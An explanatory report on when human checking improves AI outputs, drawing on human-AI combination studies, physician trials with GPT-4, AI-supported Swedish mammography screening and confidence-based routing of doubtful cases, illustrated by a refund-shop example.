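Few experiments report catch rates and false-alarm rates, but many compare people who use AI with the AI on its own. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. People with AI did an average of 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone. But they did an average of 0.23 standard deviations worse than either the people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

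The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI did better alone. When people did better, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI did better, the combination did worse than the AI by 0.54 standard deviations. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, much as a checker does.

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues in which the AI was right 73% of the time on two different tasks. People spotting fake hotel reviews scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI's advice. People identifying birds scored 81% alone and 90% with advice. The AI's error rate was 27% on both tasks, so it can't explain why people with advice did worse than the AI on one and better on the other. To get from 73% to 90%, the people identifying birds must have corrected at least 17 of every 27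 AI errors. The people judging reviews introduced more errors than they corrected.

So a human check is least likely to help on the tasks a company has most reason to give to AI, the ones AI does better than the staff. But a company that hasn't tested both can't know which is better. And a clerk who judges refunds less accurately than the model overall may still have information the model lacks, such as news of a recall.

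People may also be able to do better than they did in these experiments. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis and found that only ten included conditions in which people learned whether their answers were right. A typical experiment lasted one session of about 30 tasks, without practice. When people got both feedback and explanations of the AI's advice, the person and the AI together tended to beat the better of the two alone, by 0.30 standard deviations, though the interval included zero. When people got explanations without feedback, the two together did worse than the better one alone, by 0.31 standard deviations.

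None of the studies varied feedback experimentally, so other differences between them could explain this. Still, the pattern suggests that people can become useful checkers of AI if they find out when they were wrong. Many checkers never find out, and the discouraging average result may describe them fairly well.

### Physicians with and without a model

Medicine provides a much-discussed example of a person adding little to a model. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 physicians an hour to work through up to six written cases. Half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual references. Their median score was 76%, compared with 74% for the others, and the adjusted difference of 2 points could easily be due to chance (95% confidence interval −4 to 8). GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

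The physicians had a chatbot and had to work out what to ask it, whereas the researchers had carefully refined the prompt they used for GPT-4 alone. The result therefore doesn't show that physicians checked GPT-4's answers and made them worse. The model also received a tidy summary that clinicians had prepared, which no patient provides. Goh and colleagues warn against reading the result as support for diagnosis without a physician.

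The result also doesn't hold for all medical reasoning. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* describes a trial in which 92 physicians decided how to manage patients in five written cases. Access to GPT-4 raised their scores by 6.5 points but added about two minutes to each case.

A later trial reused the diagnostic cases but changed how physicians and the model worked together. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) instructed a version of GPT-4 to analyse each case, compare its conclusions with the physician's and comment on both. Some of the 70 physicians saw the model's analysis before answering, while the others answered first and could then revise.

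| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physician without AI | 75% |
| Physician first, then AI | 82% |
| AI first, then physician | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

Both arrangements helped physicians, so part of the problem in the earlier trial was probably how physicians used the chatbot. But neither group did better than the AI working alone. The differences between the AI and the assisted physicians could be due to chance, as could the 3-point difference between the two groups. The trial used only six cases, and the model did well on them, so there was little chance to see whether physicians can catch a model's serious mistakes.

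The order did matter for the decisions that would affect a patient most, the final diagnosis and the next steps. Physicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher on these than those who answered first (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16). This may not count against having people decide before they see the AI's answer, because that method is meant to protect them when the AI is wrong, and here it was mostly right. When physicians answered first, the AI's input raised their score on these decisions in 52 cases and lowered it in 12.

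The AI was also influenced when the physician went first. Physicians pasted their answers into the system, which was instructed to disregard them while forming its own opinion. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list contained all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time when the physician had gone first, and 3% when the AI had. Much of that agreement was presumably copying. If the refund shop wants a second opinion from its model, it should withhold the clerk's answer until the model has given its own.

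### How Swedish breast screening cut back on reading

The strongest evidence that an organisation can safely reduce human checking comes from breast cancer screening. European programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram. In a Swedish trial, about 106,000 women received either this double reading or screening in which AI determined how many radiologists read each mammogram.

Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*, describe software that gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, with roughly a tenth of examinations at each score. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The software also marked suspicious areas on examinations that scored 8 or more, but hid the marks at first. Radiologists had instructions to turn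 them on only at the end of their reading. This was a sensible precaution, since readers in an older study had missed more cancers when the software left them unmarked.

It takes time to find out which cancers a screening programme has missed, so the researchers followed the women for two years. Interval cancers are those that doctors diagnose between a clear screening result and the next screening. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) reported the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

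| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled for more tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Radiologists did 44% fewer readings, and the screening found more cancers. It correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both groups.

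The fall in interval cancers could be due to chance. The trial was designed to show that they would not rise by more than 20%, and the confidence interval excludes a rise of more than 18%. The trial is therefore good evidence that less reading didn't lead to many more missed cancers, but weak evidence that it led to fewer.

The rise from 73.8% to 80.5% also needs careful interpretation, because AI-supported reading found 76 more cancers at screening but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. Without AI, most of the extra cancers would therefore not have been diagnosed within two years. Some would probably have been found at the next screening, and finding them early may help the women. Others might never have caused harm, and finding those is called overdiagnosis. *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the trial measured neither overdiagnosis nor deaths from breast cancer. Hernström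 and colleagues found no increase in the lowest-grade early cancers, which is somewhat reassuring.

Screening also shows that a check can be worthwhile when the error rate is far below 18.5%. Fewer than 1% of the women had cancer, and of the 1,110 recalled after AI-supported reading, 772 turned out not to have it. The programme can accept these false alarms because further tests check each recall, and because a missed cancer does far more harm than an unnecessary appointment.

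### What the trial had that most companies don't

A radiologist still read every mammogram, so the AI never cleared a woman by itself. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) reports that Gommers stressed the study doesn't support replacing professionals with AI. Most of the 16 radiologists had more than five years' experience of screening. The radiologists also rolled a die before each session to decide which group's mammograms to read, so they regularly practised without AI. They would lose that practice in a programme that used AI for everyone.

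The researchers could also count many of the cancers that screening missed, because doctors eventually diagnosed them and the follow-up recorded them whether one radiologist or two had read the mammogram. Since women were randomly assigned to each kind of reading, a difference in these interval cancers between the groups would have suggested that the change in reading was the cause.

If a refund shop copied the routing without the follow-up, it would learn only that the clerk was reading fewer drafts. To find the errors that got through, it would have to audit a sample of the lightly checked replies. It could also keep checking a random group of claims the old way for a few months and audit both groups equally closely.

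Other studies have gone further in removing people. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* describes ScreenTrustCAD, a trial that compared ways of reading the same women's mammograms. AI with one radiologist found 4% more cancers than two radiologists did, and AI alone found 2% fewer, with a confidence interval from 7% fewer to 4% more. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a trial with 900 diabetic patients in which software screened for eye disease without a specialist reading the images. The software detected 87.2% of cases, missing about one in eight, and correctly cleared 90.7% of patients without the disease. These results met targets set in advance. Whether they are good enough depends partly on whether the patients would otherwise have seen a specialist or had no screening at all.

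### Sending only the doubtful cases to people

The Swedish programme gave more human attention to the cases most likely to contain a cancer. A company can do something similar by having people check only the outputs that its model marks as low-confidence. This changes the break-even calculation, because errors are more common among those outputs than overall.

Suppose the refund model answers 1,000 claims a week and gets 50 wrong. It marks 200 answers as doubtful, including 40 of the 50 wrong ones. The error rate is 20% among the doubtful answers, just above the clerk's break-even rate of 18.5%, and 1.25% among the rest. The table assumes the same catch rates and false-alarm rates as before.

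| | Answers the clerk reads | Errors fixed | Correct answers spoiled | Wrong answers to customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody checks | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Clerk checks everything | 1,000 | 22 | 95 | 123 |
| Clerk checks doubtful answers | 200 | 18 | 16 | 48 |
| Same, with a second look | 200 | 16 | 3 | 37 |

The clerk may do better than this, because people catch a larger share of errors when errors are common. But the whole benefit depends on the model's confidence being lower for answers that are more likely to be wrong.

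Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, measured how much this varies between models. Sixteen AI agents answered questions about 750 patient records, such as whether a patient had developed a kidney injury soon after a scan, and stated how confident they were. For each agent, the researchers looked for a rule that sent the less confident answers to a clinician and reached a target for overall reliability with as few referrals as possible. They then tested the rule on cases they had held back.

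GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate by themselves, getting 72.8% and 72.5% of cases right. To qualify at 76% reliability, however, GPT-5.4 needed a person to review 39.2% of its cases and Sonnet 5 only 29.6%, a difference of 96 reviews per 1,000 cases. *Introducing READY*, by Xue, Chatrath and Zhu, reports almost no correlation across all 16 agents between accuracy and how well an agent's confidence picked out the cases that needed review. Qwen-3.7-Plus was one of the least accurate agents, but its confidence picked out those cases best. A company that chooses a model by accuracy alone may therefore pay for a lot of avoidable checking.

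Chatrath and colleagues assumed that a human reviewer would get 90% of the cases right, but no clinician reviewed them. This assumption also caps the reliability of the whole system at 90%, and once the target reached about 85%, every agent needed a person to review every case. The assumption seems generous, because the cases that make a model unsure are probably often hard for people too. The physicians in the diagnostic trials averaged about 75% without AI, though on a different task.

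Routing items to human reviewers looks much less useful when the reviewers are no better than the model. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), 416 online raters judged 3,957 items, including whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe. Groups of three raters got 62.5% right by majority vote, and one of the models, Claude Sonnet, got 65.3%. On 12.7% of all items, the raters were right and Sonnet was wrong, so someone who always knew which answer to trust could have got 78.0% right.

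None of the routing methods came close to that consistently. The researchers tried 260 combinations of tasks, confidence measures and pairings of people with models. Even the best rule for each combination, picked with hindsight, averaged 0.3 points below the better source alone. The researchers chose tasks that models find hard, so the result is weak evidence about routine refunds. But it does show that people can know many things a model doesn't without anyone being able to tell when to ask them.

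When the raters chose from three answers that Sonnet had suggested, they were right on 20.6% of the items that Sonnet got wrong, compared with 36.7% without help. They did better on the items it got right, so their overall accuracy hardly changed. Shi and colleagues didn't assign this help at random, but the pattern fits the earlier experiments on wrong advice. A shop that sends doubtful claims to the clerk may do better to send the order record without the model's answer.

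### Errors the model is sure about

In the refund example, 10 of the 50 errors never reach the clerk because the model is confident about them. Requiring higher confidence may catch a few more, but the clerk then has to read many more correct answers to find each one. An error that the model is completely sure about reaches the clerk only if the clerk reviews every answer.

How many errors fall into this group depends on how well the model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. In the study by Shi and colleagues, a randomly chosen right answer from Sonnet had a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one about 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

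Agents may give even less warning during long tasks. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* examined 95 failed runs, mostly by older agent systems, and found that a problem had been flagged in only 31% of them. A company that called in a person only after a flag would have missed the rest. Yet in 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed. A language model classified the runs, so the exact shares are uncertain, but they suggest that a separate reviewer reading the record would find problems the agents didn't report.

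Sending a clerk only the doubtful claims works worst when the returns period changes and nobody updates the model. The model will apply the old period with full confidence, so the clerk's queue will look the same as it did the week before.

To notice this, the shop also has to check some of the confident answers. A random 5% of the 800 would be 40 a week. At the usual error rate of 1.25%, that sample would contain about one wrong answer every two weeks. But if the new returns period made a quarter of the confident answers wrong, about ten of the 40 would be wrong in the first week.
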